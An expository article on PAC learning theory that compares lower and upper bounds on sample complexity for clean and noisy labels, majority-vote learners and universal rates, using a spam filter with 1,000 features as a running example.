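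The exact solution shows that the announced bound is false as well as unproven. If H contains every labelling of the 1,001 emails, the voting rule's average excess risk falls to ε/8 after about 1.85d/ε² examples, or 18.5 million. By Markov's inequality, the excess risk then exceeds ε with probability at most 1/8, so the learner succeeds with less than a quarter of the 80 million examples.

### How much slack remains

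The best entry in the table is still too low for the spam filter. With 242,372 examples and a bias of about 0.048, the voting rule exceeds the 1% limit about 93% of the time by a normal approximation, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it does so at least 1.6% of the time.

The gap comes from the conversion to a probability, which uses only the average excess risk and its cap. It allows for a learner that is wrong about every email on a few samples and nearly perfect on the rest. But the votes on the 1,001 emails are almost independent, so the number of wrong decisions is usually close to its average. On a typical sample the learner misjudges about 227 emails, give or take 13, and 208 are enough to exceed the limit.

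Taking this into account raises the minimum. When fair coins choose the directions, the correct directions at different points are independent given the sample, so majority vote minimizes the probability of making more than any given number of mistakes. No learner can therefore have a lower failure probability. By the normal approximation, majority vote needs roughly 375,000 examples to reach a 1% failure probability for the hardest bias. The bound with 41.3 is about two-thirds of that figure, and the original bound with 320 is about a twelfth.

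### When the number of features matters

The bound that depends on d adds nothing until it exceeds the single-coin bound, which is 25,456 examples at ε = δ = 0.01.

With the constant 320, the dimension term exceeds the δ term only when d passes about 815. Under the 1999 theorem, a filter with 500 word counts (d = 501) needs at least 15,657 examples because of its dimension and 25,456 because of δ, so its minimum is 25,456, the same as for a filter with one word count. With the constant 41.3, the crossover falls to about d = 105, and the minimum for the 500-word filter rises to 121,308.

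Both bounds grow as 1/ε², so the crossover, the value of d above which the VC-dimension bound is larger than the coin bound, hardly depends on ε, but it does depend on δ. For δ = 0.000001, the coin bound is 117,348 examples, and the crossover is at about d = 3,755 with the constant 320, or 485 with 41.3. A stronger coin bound also raises the crossover. The affinity bound requires 32,188 examples at δ = 0.01, which moves the crossover with 320 to about 1,030, just above the spam filter's VC dimension of 1,001.

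Requiring high confidence increases the sample size by a much larger factor when d is small. With one point, the learner needs only about 289 examples for a worst-case average excess risk of 1%, but about 54,000 to keep the excess risk to 1% with 99% confidence, because a single wrong decision accounts for the whole error and the learner has to make it very unlikely. With 1,001 points, the corresponding numbers are about 289,000 and 375,000. The higher confidence adds only about 30% here because good and bad luck at different points mostly cancel.

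### Easy and hard classes with the same dimension

The value 0.16997√(d/m) is exact when the domain is a shattered set of d points. For any other class of VC-dimension d, it is a lower bound, because an adversary can put all the probability on a shattered set of d points and give the learner the same problem.

But the adversary may have better options in a richer class. Threshold rules on the whole numbers from 1 to a million have VC-dimension 1, and so does a class with two rules on a single point, so the d-coin bound is the same for both. With the threshold rules, the adversary can also spread the probability over many points and hide the position of the best threshold among them, so the learner may need more examples. The same applies to half-spaces on 1,000 features. The figure of 375,000 examples estimates what the shattered set alone requires, and emails outside that set can only make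 the worst case harder.

Kontorovich and Pinelis define a second constant for the hardest class of each dimension. A theorem in Anthony and Bartlett's book shows that ERM's average excess risk is at most a constant times √(d/m) for every class, which implies that this second constant is finite. The theorem doesn't give its value, and Kontorovich and Pinelis wrote that calculating it exactly seemed beyond current methods.

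Work from 2026 still leaves the exact constant open. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* constructs a learner whose excess risk matches the lower bounds at every fixed value of the best risk L*, but only up to universal constants. Zou likewise gives the optimum for ordinary hypothesis classes only up to a constant factor.

*A Refinement of Vapnik--Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) works on the upper-bound side of the gap, using a normal approximation to sharpen the theorem's constants. The theorem limits how far the observed frequencies in a sample can stray from the true probabilities, for all rules in a class at once. For half-spaces, the estimate depends on the number of ways to label a sample of size m, which the paper bounds by (em/d)^d. This factor is far larger than the 2^d labellings of the shattered set, so the estimate doesn't produce an upper-bound counterpart to 0.16997.

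## How does the minimum change between clean and noisy labels?

The lower bounds of order d/ε for clean labels and d/ε² for noisy ones came from two different hard distributions. Both belong to one family, and its other members give lower bounds for labels with only a little noise.

### One distribution with two settings

The construction uses a shattered set of d points. One heavy point has probability 1 − q and always has the same label. The other r = d − 1 points, the light points, share probability q equally. Each light point's label has bias α, and a separate fair coin toss for each point decides in advance which label is more likely. The learner may know everything except the results of these tosses.

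The excess risk of a rule is qα times the fraction of light points at which it picks the less likely label. Let q = 4ε/α, so that qα = 4ε. The learner then breaks its guarantee if it is wrong at more than a quarter of the light points. A learner that guesses is wrong at about half of them, so it has to find out which way most of the coins lean, and each coin takes about 1/α² tosses. Among m examples, a light point appears about mq/r times. Setting this equal to 1/α² gives

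m ≈ r/(qα²) = r/(4αε),

which is of order d/(αε).

If α = 1, this is the heavy-point distribution. One label determines the correct prediction at each point, the light points have total probability q = 4ε, and the minimum number of examples is of order d/ε. As α shrinks, q has to grow, reaching its maximum of 1 when α = 4ε. The heavy point then has probability zero, every example is a toss of a coin with bias 4ε, and the minimum is of order d/ε².

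Between these extremes, halving α doubles the minimum, because each coin needs four times as many tosses but the light points appear twice as often. In the spam example with ε = 0.01, a bias of 0.1 makes the one-word emails 40% of the mail, and d/(αε) is 1,001,000, ten times the figure for clean labels.

### The best risk decides which term is larger

The best rule errs only at light points, where it is wrong with probability (1 − α)/2, so L* = q(1 − α)/2. Substituting q = 4ε/α gives L* = 2ε/α − 2ε, or 1/α = 1 + L*/(2ε). The order of the minimum is therefore

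d/(αε) = d/ε + dL*/(2ε²).

The first term comes from the examples needed to find rare points, and the second from those needed to overcome noise. The construction works for L* up to 1/2 − 2ε, where q reaches 1. Some such limit is necessary. When L* = 1/2, random guessing is as good as the best rule, so a learner needs no examples, as Devroye and Lugosi point out.

A similar argument gives the dependence on δ. Devroye and Lugosi compare one pattern of likelier labels with its exact opposite. Any rule the learner outputs is wrong on at least half of the light points under one of the two patterns. Examples at the light points therefore act like tosses of a single coin, and the learner must identify the direction of its bias with probability 1 − δ. That takes about ln(1/δ)/α² tosses, and only a fraction q of the examples fall on light points. For ε ≤ L* ≤ 1/4, their bound is (L*/(4ε²)) ln(1/(4δ)),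 or 2,012 examples when L* = 0.25 and ε = δ = 0.01.

With the two-point bound for clean labels, the parts combine into

m ≥ c (d + ln(1/δ)) (L*/ε² + 1/ε),

where c is a positive constant that is the same for all values of d, ε, δ and L* in the allowed range.

The table shows the two terms for the spam filter. It omits the constant and also ln(1/δ), which would add less than half a percent. The last column gives proven minimums for the same construction, found by counting bits as in the earlier sections. The learner needs about 187 bits, and each example supplies at most q times the information in one label of bias α.

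| L* | Light points' share q | Label bias α | d/ε | dL*/ε² | Sum | Proven by counting bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 100,100 | 0 | 100,100 | 4,669 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.667 | 100,100 | 100,100 | 200,200 | 8,894 |
| 0.25 | 54% | 0.074 | 100,100 | 2,502,500 | 2,602,600 | 87,298 |

The two terms are equal when L* = ε. At ε = 0.01, if the best half-space misclassifies far fewer than 1% of emails, the filter needs about as many examples as with clean labels. If the best half-space misclassifies 25%, the noise term makes up 96% of the total. For any fixed L* above zero, the noise term dominates as ε shrinks. With L* = 0.01, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the sum from 200,200 to about 11 million, a factor of 55. With clean labels, the factor would be 10.

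The same bound also limits the accuracy that m examples can guarantee. For every learner there is a distribution with best risk L* on which, with probability at least δ, the excess risk is at least a constant times

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

With 100,000 emails and the constant left out, this is 1.0 percentage point at L* = 0, 2.0 at L* = 0.01 and 6.0 at L* = 0.25. Apart from the δ term, the square root is the noise term, and it is the larger part when L*m exceeds the VC-dimension d. L*m is the number of training examples that the best rule gets wrong on average.

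### How the bound developed, and which classes it covers

Devroye and Lugosi's 1995 lower bound of order √(L*(d − 1)/m) on the average excess risk comes from this construction. They also proved one of order (d − 1)/m for sample sizes below 2(d − 1)/L*, which is 200,000 for the spam filter if L* = 0.01. In *Lower Bounds for Empirical Classifier Selection*, a chapter of their 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi concluded that essentially no way of choosing a classifier is much better than minimizing the number of training errors.

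Jean-Yves Audibert improved some of the chapter's constants by a factor of more than 1,000 in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*. For every class with d ≥ 2 and every L* between 0 and 1/2, he showed that the worst-case average excess risk is at least the larger of

√(L*(d − 1)/(32m)) and 2(d − 1)/(27m),

once m is at least 4d/(9(1 − 2L*)²). To get the average excess risk down to 1%, the spam filter needs at least 78,125 examples if L* = 0.25 and 7,408 if L* = 0.01.

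*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) stated the combined bound, with d, δ and L* together, and credited it to the 1996 chapter. Two years later, *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, by Zhivotovskiy and two other coauthors, gave a learner that attains the bound at every L*. A footnote in that paper corrects the credit, explaining that the exact formula appears in neither of the two older works but follows from them.

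The missing step is a tight upper limit on the excess risk, which Devroye and Lugosi did not use when they converted their average into a bound with ε and δ. In the construction the excess risk can't exceed qα = 4ε, so an average of 1.5ε implies that it exceeds ε with probability at least 1/6.

The 2026 paper claims the combined bound only for some class of each VC-dimension d ≥ 1, but its construction needs only a shattered set of at least two points, so it applies to every class with d ≥ 2. The bound can't hold for every class with d = 1. For example, if H contains only the rules "always spam" and "never spam" and L* = 0, one labeled email is enough to identify the correct rule, however small ε and δ are.

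### Noise that stays away from 50/50

L* measures the total amount of noise but not where it occurs. Suppose 96% of emails are blank and a quarter of those are spam, while each one-word email always has the same label. The best filter is then wrong on 24% of the mail, but learning is no harder than with clean labels, because the learner may already know how to label blank emails. The bound for L* = 0.24 is much higher because the distribution used to prove it puts the noise on the one-word emails, whose labels are close to fair coin tosses.

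In *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (2006), Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec limit the noise. They assume that the label bias is at least some fixed h at every point, and that H contains the rule that always outputs the likelier label. If h = 1, the labels are clean, and if h = 0, the first assumption allows any amount of noise.

For every class with d ≥ 2 and every m ≥ d, they proved that the worst-case average excess risk is at least a constant times the smaller of d/(mh) and √(d/m). Their proof uses the construction above with α = h. Each light point has probability 2/(9mh²), so it appears in the sample 2/(9h²) times on average, too rarely to show which way its coin is biased. This gives the bound (d − 1)/(54mh) from the section on noisy labels. If h is below √((d − 1)/m), the assumption doesn't help the learner. The adversary can still set the bias to √((d − 1)/m), which already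 gives a bound of order √(d/m).

The minimum sample size is of order d/(hε) when h is larger than ε. If every email has a label bias of at least 0.5, the spam filter needs 200,200 examples, ignoring constants. If the bias is exactly 0.5 everywhere, L* is 0.25, for which the table gives 2,602,600. But the assumption is strong, because a single type of email that is spam 51% of the time lowers h to 0.02, and the best half-space has to be the best of all possible rules.

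### An extra logarithm for some classes

For a class that consists of all labelings of d points, d/(mh) is the right order, and ERM achieves it. For richer classes, Massart and Nédélec proved a higher bound. Suppose that, for some number D and for every N, there are N points from which the rules in H can pick out any D, labeling those 1 and the rest 0. If h is at least √(D/m), the worst-case average excess risk is then at least a constant times

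(1 − h) (D/(mh)) (1 + ln(mh²/D)).

Half-spaces in the plane meet the condition with D = 1, because a straight line can separate any one of N points on a circle from the rest. Half-spaces on n features meet it with D = n/2, rounded down, so D is 500 for the spam filter.

In the proof, D of the N points have 1 as their likelier label, and the learner has to find them. N is chosen so that each point appears about ln(mh²/D)/h² times. That would be enough to determine the likelier label of a single point, but with so many points, some whose likelier label is 0 will look like one of the D by chance.

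For the spam filter, the logarithm has no practical effect on the proven minimum, because the bound with the logarithm has a constant of only about 0.0015. With h = 0.5, it exceeds (d − 1)/(54mh) only when m is above roughly 2 × 10^24.

Massart and Nédélec didn't know whether they could remove the factor 1 − h. For learners that may output any rule, it can't disappear entirely, because at h = 1 the labels are clean and some learner needs only order d/ε examples, with no logarithm. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016) make this point in *Localization of VC Classes* and investigate which classes have the logarithm.

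One relevant quantity is the star number, the largest number of points for which some rule in H has, for each point, a partner in H that disagrees with it at that point and at none of the others. Threshold rules have star number 2, since a threshold between two neighbouring points can move past either one. Their excess risk has no logarithm that grows with m. Half-spaces in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number. But Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke show that d and the star number together don't determine the minimum. They instead use a measure of how many clearly different rules lie close to the best one. For a broad family of classes, this measure gives upper and lower bounds that match up to constants, as long as h stays away from 0 and 1.

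A logarithm also appears in the bound that depends on L*, but only for proper learners. Hanneke and colleagues use a class on about d/L* points whose rules output 0 at exactly d of them. If every true label is 1, each rule in the class is wrong at d points, a fraction L* of the total. An improper learner can output 1 everywhere and make no mistakes, but a proper learner has to choose d points to get wrong. They prove that for every proper learner, including ERM, some distribution gives an excess risk of at least a constant times √(L*d ln(1/L*)/m) with probability at least 1/16. This holds when L* is below a fixed constant and above a constant times d ln(m/d)/m. The logarithm multiplies the noise term in the sample size by ln(1/L*), or about 4.6 when L* = 0.01.

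## Does any learner get by with as few examples as the lower bounds demand?

Yes, some learner matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, whether the labels are clean or noisy. But the constants in the known upper and lower bounds are far apart. For the spam filter, explicit guarantees require about a hundred times the proven minimum number of examples with clean labels, and tens of thousands of times the minimum with noisy ones.

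### Noisy labels: ERM is enough

Suppose every rule in H has an error rate on the training sample within ε/2 of its true error probability. Then ERM has an excess risk of at most ε, because the rule it picks does at least as well on the sample as the best rule in H, and the sample error rate of each of these two rules is off by at most ε/2. For a single rule, order ln(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough to bring the sample error rate this close to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, but it is harder to do this for all the rules at once.

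The usual proof starts from the fact that the rules in H can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways. The chance that at least one of these labellings has a misleading training error is at most the sum of their separate chances. Summing adds a multiple of d ln(m/d) to ln(1/δ), so the proof needs a sample of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². The version in Anthony and Bartlett's textbook is (64/ε²)(2d ln(12/ε) + ln(4/δ)), which is about 9.1 billion examples for the spam filter.

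Adding up the chances gives a loose bound because many labellings nearly coincide. If two rules disagree on one training example in a thousand, their training error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so when one rate is misleading, the other usually is too. Talagrand's 1994 theorem uses this to remove the factor ln(1/ε). The technique is called chaining, and Zou traces it to work by Richard Dudley in 1967 and David Haussler in 1995.

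Chaining approximates each labelling with one from a short list, then with a closer one from a longer list, and so on until it reaches the labelling itself. The gap between a rule's training error and its true error is then a sum of corrections, one for each step. The correction at step j changes only a fraction of order 2^−j of the labels, so its typical random fluctuation is about √(2^−j/m) instead of √(1/m). The list at step j needs about (C·2^j)^d entries, where C is a constant, and the largest of K random fluctuations is about √(2 ln K) times the typical one. Step j therefore contributes order √(d·j·2^−j/m). The factors √(j·2^−j) sum to at most about 4.1 however many steps there are, so the total is of order √(d/m), with no logarithmic factor.

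For the spam filter, this improvement is only theoretical. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* tracks the constant in a chaining proof, and the result implies that ERM's average excess risk is at most 60√(d/m). This bound falls to 1% at about 36 billion examples, four times the textbook figure. With these constants, chaining gives a smaller number of examples than the textbook bound only when ε is below about 10^−11.

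### Clean labels: some consistent learners need a logarithm

In the realizable setting, ERM may output any rule in H that fits the sample. Vapnik and, later, Blumer and colleagues proved that every such consistent learner succeeds with order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Anthony and Bartlett's version, (4/ε)(d ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)), gives about 2.8 million examples for the spam filter. Some consistent learners require the ln(1/ε) factor, so no better proof can remove it from a bound that covers them all. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues credit this result to David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth.

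Suppose there are N equally likely points, and H contains every rule that outputs 1 on at most d of them. H shatters any d points but no set of d + 1, so its VC-dimension is d. If the true rule outputs 0 everywhere, every example has the label 0, and a consistent learner must output 0 at the points it has seen. But it may output 1 at d unseen points. Suppose it does so whenever at least d points remain unseen. Its error is then d/N, which is just above ε if N is just below d/ε.

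This learner fails until fewer than d points remain unseen. After m draws, the average number of unseen points is about N·e^(−m/N), which falls to d when

m = N ln(N/d) ≈ (d/ε) ln(1/ε).

The calculation is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every item in a collection. With d = 1,001 and ε = 0.01, N is 100,099. The learner still fails about half the time after 461,000 examples, and it needs about 468,000 to fail at most 1% of the time. The textbook's 2.8 million is only about six times what the worst consistent learners need.

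The argument also applies to half-spaces on 1,000 features. These half-spaces can pick out any 500 of N suitably placed points (see the previous section), so 500 can replace d. A program that returns an arbitrary half-space fitting the data can still fail half the time after 230,000 clean emails.

In the first example, a different consistent learner avoids the problem by outputting 1 only where it has seen a 1. A small change to H makes the problem unavoidable for every proper learner. Suppose each rule outputs 1 at exactly d points, the true rule's d points have probability zero, and 50,050 other points are equally likely. Every example again has the label 0. A proper learner must label d points 1, and only the points with probability zero are safe choices, but it can't distinguish them from ordinary points missing from the sample. After about 196,000 examples, about 1,001 ordinary points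 are still unseen, so on average half of the learner's choices are ordinary points and its error is 1%. In general, reaching an average error of ε in this construction takes about (d/(2ε)) ln(1/(2ε)) examples.

One improper learner outputs 1 only at points it has seen with the label 1, even if there are fewer than d of them. It errs only at positive points missing from the sample. A point with probability p is missing with probability (1 − p)^m, so it adds p(1 − p)^m to the average error, and this is never more than 1/(em). With at most d positive points, the average error is at most d/(em) under every distribution. When d = 1,001, the learner needs at most 36,825 examples to bring its average error down to 1%, about twice the minimum of 18,394 that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' method gives for average error.

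### Predicting one hidden label

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found an improper learner that works for every class, and published it in full in 1994. It lists every way that H can label the m training points and the new point together. These labellings are the nodes of the one-inclusion graph, and an edge joins any two that differ at exactly one point. Either one or two labellings agree with the training labels. If there is one, it gives the prediction. If there are two, they share an edge, and an arrow on that edge, fixed in advance, determines which one the learner picks.

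For threshold rules on three points, the labellings are 000, 001, 011 and 111, which form a chain. If each arrow points towards the labelling with more zeros, the learner predicts 0 for a hidden middle point when the outer labels are 0 and 1. The learner errs when an arrow points away from the true labelling, and each labelling has at most one such arrow. So when each of the three points is hidden in turn, the learner errs on at most one of them, whichever threshold is true.

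Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any subset of the nodes has at most d edges per node. We can therefore always direct the edges so that at most d arrows leave any node. The new point comes from the same distribution as the training points, so it is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 points. The average error is therefore at most d/(m + 1), which is 1% at 100,099 examples when d = 1,001.

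The graph is usually far too large to build, but for half-spaces, a support vector machine is a practical alternative with the same bound on average error. It picks the separating half-space whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training points. At most n + 1 examples determine that boundary, where n is the number of features. Leaving out any other example doesn't change the result, so at most n + 1 = d examples can be misclassified when each is left out in turn.

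An average error of 1% still allows an error of 10% on one training sample in ten. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* cites a 2023 paper showing that the graph learner can have this problem: for some choices of arrows, its probability of a large error is no better than Markov's inequality guarantees. Reaching ε = δ = 0.01 with Markov's inequality alone takes about 10 million examples.

Splitting the data takes fewer examples. A learner can divide 1.8 million clean emails into five training blocks of 330,000 and a test block of 150,000, and train a support vector machine on each training block. The resulting half-spaces have an average error of at most 0.303%, so each has an error above 0.8% with probability at most 38%, and all five do with probability at most 0.8%. If at least one has an error of at most 0.8%, the half-space with the fewest mistakes on the test block has an error of at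 most 1% with probability above 99.9%. The total failure probability is below 1%, so 1.8 million examples are enough.

This method needs order (d/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, whereas the lower bound is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. In 2020 Olivier Bousquet, Steve Hanneke and colleagues proved that a single support vector machine matches the lower bound for half-spaces, up to a constant factor.

### Majority votes

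For general classes, Hanneke removed both logarithms in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* by letting many consistent classifiers vote. The proof builds on an observation by Hans Ulrich Simon in 2015. Suppose classifier A errs on a region of probability r, and a consistent learner trains classifier B on s independent examples. About rs of those examples fall in A's region, and B labels them all correctly. By the usual guarantee for consistent learners, B's error within the region is at most of order d ln(rs/d)/(rs). Multiplying by r shows that A and B err together with probability at most of order (d/s) ln(rs/d). If r is of order d/s, the logarithm is a constant.

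Hanneke's algorithm arranges the data so that this argument works repeatedly. It sets aside three quarters of the sample as three equal blocks and trains three groups of classifiers. Every classifier in a group trains on the same two blocks plus parts of the remaining quarter, which the algorithm divides in the same way. Group 1 trains on blocks 2 and 3, so block 1 is fresh data for checking its vote, while every classifier in groups 2 and 3 has trained on block 1. When the overall vote is wrong at a point, at least one group's vote is wrong there, and at least a quarter of the classifiers in the other two groups are wrong there too. By Simon's argument, few points meet both conditions. With 4^10 (about a million) examples, the algorithm trains 59,049 classifiers, each on about two thirds of the data.

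Hanneke's guarantee is (1800/ε)(d + ln(18/δ)) examples, which has the same form as the lower bound. For the spam filter, this is about 182 million examples, 64 times the textbook figure for any consistent learner. Ignoring δ, Hanneke's formula gives a smaller number than the textbook one only when ε is below about 10^−194. Hanneke writes that reducing the constant by more than about a factor of ten may require a substantially different analysis.

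Bagging, a simpler voting method, also matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. It trains each classifier on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, and takes a majority vote. Practitioners had used it for decades before *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022), by Kasper Green Larsen, proved its optimality. A resample as large as the original omits any given example with probability about 37%, so each example is unseen by many of the classifiers.

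The simplest method splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one consistent classifier on each, and takes a majority vote of the three. A 2024 paper proved that the average error of this learner is optimal and conjectured that its confidence bound is too. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

The majority is wrong only where at least two classifiers are. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random block of m examples is wrong at x. The average error of one classifier is the average of p(x). The classifiers are independent, so two of them are wrong together with an average probability equal to the average of p(x)². Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound the probability that p(x) exceeds a, for a random point x, by

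(160/(am)) (d ln(e/a) + 1).

For one classifier, this bound allows each range of p(x), such as 1/4 to 1/2 or 1/8 to 1/4, to add at least as much to the average error as the range above it, so the contributions can add up to a logarithm or more. With two classifiers, p(x) is squared, so its small values contribute much less and the total is at most 320(2d + 1)/m. A similar argument for higher powers gives the bound for a given δ.

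Rawal and Zhivotovskiy used a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to shorten a proof that Rawal had already found. The new proof is short, but its constant is 10^7, so its guarantee for the spam filter requires about 10^12 examples.

### One learner for every noise level

ERM achieves the optimal rate when L* is a fixed number above zero, and majority votes achieve it when L* = 0. Between these cases, the best guarantee for ERM has an extra factor of √ln(1/L*) in the noise term and an extra factor of ln(m/d) in the other term. The previous section showed that every proper learner needs the first factor on some distributions. In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (August 2026), Markus Mathiasen, Jian Qian and Nikita Zhivotovskiy constructed an improper learner that is optimal at every L*.

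The new proof extends the one-inclusion graph. With noise, the true labelling may be one that no rule in H produces, so the graph must contain all 2^n labellings of n points. The number of arrows leaving a labelling must now be close to ρ, the fewest mistakes that any rule in H makes on it. In 1999, Philip Long chose arrows so that at most about 15(ρ + d) leave each labelling. When L* = 10%, the resulting error bound exceeds 100%, so the new proof needed a factor of exactly 1 on ρ.

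To get it, pick a random half of the points, find the rule in H that fits them best, and use it to predict a label outside that half. Two labellings that differ only at the hidden point lead to the same fitted rule, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all random halves, this divides each edge between its two ends. The share of edges charged to any labelling is at most ρ plus a term for overfitting, which chaining bounds. If the best rule's error rate on the n points is L̂, the resulting learner, predicting each label from the others, has an error rate of at most

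L̂ + 120√(dL̂/n) + 7,202d/n.

This bounds only an average, so the learner trains on a growing series of prefixes of the sample and averages the predictions, which controls the probability of a large error. The averaged prediction lies between −1 and 1. Rounding it at zero could double the error, which is harmless only when L* = 0, so the learner chooses the cutoff on fresh data. This step raises the constant in the bound from 17,000 to 2 × 10^8. For the spam filter with ε = δ = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 2 × 10^13 examples if L* = 0 and about 10^23 if L* = 0.25.

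The three mathematicians used OpenAI models to study special cases before they found the general argument. Afterwards they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a prompt with hints for the later steps but none for the proof of the key lemma. The model produced an essentially correct outline of that proof in 11 of 16 runs.

### Rules with gaps and labels without noise

Two papers from November 2026 study variations of the agnostic problem. Zou's paper, mentioned earlier, covers partial concept classes, such as half-spaces that give no answer near their boundary. The best previous learner for these classes needed an extra factor of order ln²(d/ε) in the number of examples.

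Zou's learner removes this factor. It flips each training label with some probability between 0 and 1/2, tries both labels for the new point, and favours the one that lets some rule in the class fit the labels with fewer mistakes. It then averages over all possible flips, which makes it deterministic but takes exponential time. At flip rate 0, the fewest mistakes any rule can make is the number the best rule makes on the real data. At rate 1/2, the labels are pure noise, and a version of chaining limits how well the class can fit them. The learner's average error when each label is hidden in turn depends only on these two extremes. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the first draft of the paper.

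In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) keep ordinary classes but assume that the same point always has the same label, though no rule in H has to match all the labels. A learner can then memorize every label it sees. How many examples this saves depends on the diameter K, the largest number of points on which two rules in H disagree. For finite K, the sample complexity is at most of order K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε, apart from logarithms and terms that depend on δ. If K is 1,000d, this is 10d/ε, whereas the earlier bound was of order 1,000d/ε. Half-spaces have infinite diameter, and for such classes the number of examples needed still grows at least as fast as ln(1/δ)/ε².

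### The gap for the spam filter

The table gives the minimums and guarantees for ε = δ = 0.01.

| Examples for the spam filter | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary, by the theorems of 1989 and 1999 | 3,125 | 31,282 |
| Necessary, by sharper calculations | 16,483 | 242,373 |
| Enough for a support vector machine on split data | 1.8 million | no guarantee |
| Enough for ERM, by Anthony and Bartlett's textbook | 2.8 million | 9.1 billion |
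| Enough for Hanneke's majority vote | 182 million | no guarantee |
| Enough for a majority of three | 10^12 | no guarantee |
| Enough for the learner that is optimal at every L* | 2 × 10^13 | 10^23 (L* = 0.25) |

The textbook guarantee for clean labels requires about 900 times as many examples as the 1989 lower bound, and the one for noisy labels requires about 37,000 times as many as the best lower bound. The guarantees for learners with the optimal growth rate have the largest constants, because their proofs are designed to remove logarithmic factors, which are small at ε = 0.01.

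With noisy labels, much of the gap may come from loose upper bounds. ERM needs only about 375,000 examples on the hard distribution from the lower-bound proof. The upper bound of 9.1 billion must also hold for every other distribution, but no one has found a distribution on which learning half-spaces takes anywhere near that many examples.

The gap is smallest for average error with clean labels. To reduce average error to 1%, a support vector machine needs at most 100,099 examples, less than six times the minimum of about 18,394 for any learner.

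## When can a learner succeed with fewer examples than the bound demands?

The adversary in the lower-bound proofs can pick a new distribution for each sample size m and accuracy ε, but a real source of data doesn't change when someone collects more of it. If the distribution stays fixed as m grows, the error can fall much faster than the worst-case rate.

On a fixed distribution, a learner's error can fall exponentially with the number of examples m. In the heavy-point distribution for ε = 0.01, for example, the 1,000 one-word emails share 8% of the mail. A learner that memorizes its sample and guesses the other labels has an average error of 0.04 × (1 − 0.00008)^m, which is 1.07% with 16,483 examples but only 0.0013% with 100,000. An adversary who knows that the learner will get 100,000 examples would choose a distribution in which the one-word emails share only 1% of the mail. The same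 learner's average error is then 0.18%, more than a hundred times as high. Each distribution has its own exponential error curve, and the bound of order d/m follows whichever curve is highest at each m.

### Rates for a fixed distribution

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) studied how fast the error can fall when the distribution is fixed. They call a class learnable at rate R if one learner has, for every realizable distribution, an average error of at most C·R(cm) at every m. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution, which the PAC model does not allow. The paper proves that for every class with at least three rules, the best rate is e^(−m), 1/m or arbitrarily slow.

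Threshold rules on the whole numbers can be learned at the exponential rate. A learner can use the smallest number it has seen labeled 1 as its threshold, and output 0 everywhere if it has seen none. Let b be the smallest number with positive probability and the label 1. Once b appears in the sample, the learner makes no more mistakes, and the probability that b is still missing after m examples is (1 − P(b))^m.

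On the real numbers there may be no smallest such point, and the best rate for threshold rules is 1/m. An adversary can build a hard distribution by starting with the point 1/2, continuing with 1/4 or 3/4, and repeatedly halving the interval that contains the threshold. The k-th point has probability 2^(−k), and a fair coin toss fixes each label. A point's position reveals the labels of all earlier points but not its own. After m examples, the learner has typically missed some point whose probability is about 1/m, and it can only guess that point's label. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) uses this argument to show that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which its average error is at least 1/(33m) for infinitely many m.

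The adversary's points form an infinite Littlestone tree, named after Nick Littlestone, who studied learners that predict one label at a time. Each point in the tree has two successors, one for each label, and for every finite path, some rule in H fits the labels along it. A class has the exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree. Threshold rules on the whole numbers have none, because once a number such as 8 has the label 1, only finitely many thresholds remain.

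The class of all rules on the whole numbers requires arbitrarily slow rates. An adversary can spread the probability so thinly over large numbers that the unseen numbers keep a substantial share of it for as long as the adversary likes. A class has arbitrarily slow rates exactly when it has an infinite tree whose nodes are shattered sets of increasing size. A class of finite VC-dimension has no such tree, so its rate is never slower than 1/m.

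A class with infinite VC-dimension can still be learned quickly on each fixed distribution. Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, consider all rules on the real numbers that output 1 at only finitely many points. These rules shatter every finite set, so no sample size works for all distributions. But a learner that outputs 1 only at points it has seen labeled 1 can err only on points labeled 1 that it hasn't seen. Only finitely many points are labeled 1, so its error falls exponentially with sample size on each fixed distribution.

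An exponential rate can't be used to work out how much data to collect, because its constants depend on the unknown distribution. A computer stores the weights of a half-space in finitely many bits, so the half-spaces it can represent form a finite class, and every finite class has the exponential rate. But 1,001 weights of 32 bits each have up to 2^32,032 settings, and some rules may differ only on extremely rare emails, so the exponential decline may begin only at sample sizes that nobody will ever reach.

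### Half-spaces on a fixed distribution

For half-spaces with real-valued features, a fixed distribution can be almost as hard as the worst case. Suppose each email contains only one of the 1,000 listed words, and that word makes up a share u of the email's text. A half-space with offset 1 and weight −1/z on that word outputs 1 exactly when u ≤ z. Since each word has its own weight, learning a half-space here involves learning 1,000 independent thresholds.

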